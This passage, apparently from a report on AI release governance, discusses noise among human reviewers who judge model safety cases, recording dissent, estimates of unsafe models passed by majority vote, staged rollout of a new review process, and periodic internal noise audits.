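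A more serious objection is that pressure to agree may silence the one reviewer who sees the flaw. Hesselberg and colleagues cite an argument that managers should choose reviewers for their different expertise, so very high agreement may be worrying. If a security specialist and a biologist always give the same ratings, the company is probably wasting the knowledge of at least one of them.

A developer can avoid much of this conflict by standardising how reviewers decide but not how they search for flaws. Reviewers would use the same definition of severe harm and the same limit on acceptable risk, but each could examine the model in their own way. Rating each part of the case separately also helps, because a specialist's low score for one part stays visible even if the overall average is high.

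The company should also record dissent. An objecting reviewer would write down their evidence, how sure they are, and what would change their mind. Whoever approves the release would have to answer in writing, and both statements would go to the board. Six months later, someone would check whether the predicted problem had appeared.

Dissent is worth recording because, with three independent reviewers, more than nine in ten of the majority's wrong releases would have an objector. A majority would pass 10.4 per cent of unsafe models, 9.6 per cent by two votes to one and 0.8 per cent unanimously. Most lone objections would still be false alarms. If one model in ten is unsafe, a model that passes by two votes to one has about a 1 in 37 chance of being unsafe, compared with 1 in 580 after three approvals. One objection should prompt another look, but it does not show that the majority is wrong.

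Recording dissent works only if reviewers feel safe objecting. If a company records no dissents for a year, it should compare its meeting records with reviewers' private ratings before concluding that everyone agreed.

### Repeating the audit

A second audit may find less noise for reasons other than the new process. In the Norwegian trial, the ICC for the average of three reviewers rose from 0.334 to 0.428 between the two years, although the individual reports had no measurable effect on scores. Hesselberg and colleagues suggest that the rise may have come from reviewers gaining experience.

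A developer can allow for this by introducing the change in stages:

1. Write three sets of cases with a similar mix of difficulty, and put new known-answer cases in each, some safe and some unsafe.
2. Have all reviewers judge a set under the old process.
3. Randomly choose half of them to learn the new process, then have everyone judge another set.
4. Train the remaining reviewers and give everyone the last set.

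If the change works, the trained half should improve more than the others in the second round, and the others should catch up in the third. An outside panel should judge the same cases each time, so the auditor can see whether the insiders have come to agree more with the panel or only with one another.

| Noise | Missed flaws | What the developer should do |
|---|---|---|
| Falls | Fall | Keep the change |
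| Falls | Stay the same | Keep it if consistency is worth the cost, and look for shared errors |
| Falls | Rise | Reverse the change |
| Stays the same | Fall | Keep the change, because reviewers have become more accurate |

The auditor should count wrongly blocked safe models as well, or a panel that had merely become stricter would appear to have improved.

One developer's panel could reveal only large effects. With five reviewers in each half, the true level noise could be anywhere from 0.6 to 2.9 times the estimate. If ten reviewers missed 9 planted flaws out of 20 before the change and 5 out of 20 after it, the improvement could easily be due to chance. Several developers could use the same invented cases and pool their results.

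The auditor should also report separate results for reviewers who took part in every round, since overall noise might fall only because the strictest reviewer left the company.

A board could give this work to an internal audit team. Gomez and colleagues describe an arrangement in which an in-house head of audit reports to the board and brings in outside specialists. They expect audits of governance, which include checks on how a company approves releases, to cost less and go out of date more slowly than audits of models. An annual noise audit might therefore be enough, with an extra one after a major change to the process. Before each audit, the board should write down which results would make it abandon the new process, so that nobody can change the criteria after seeing the data.
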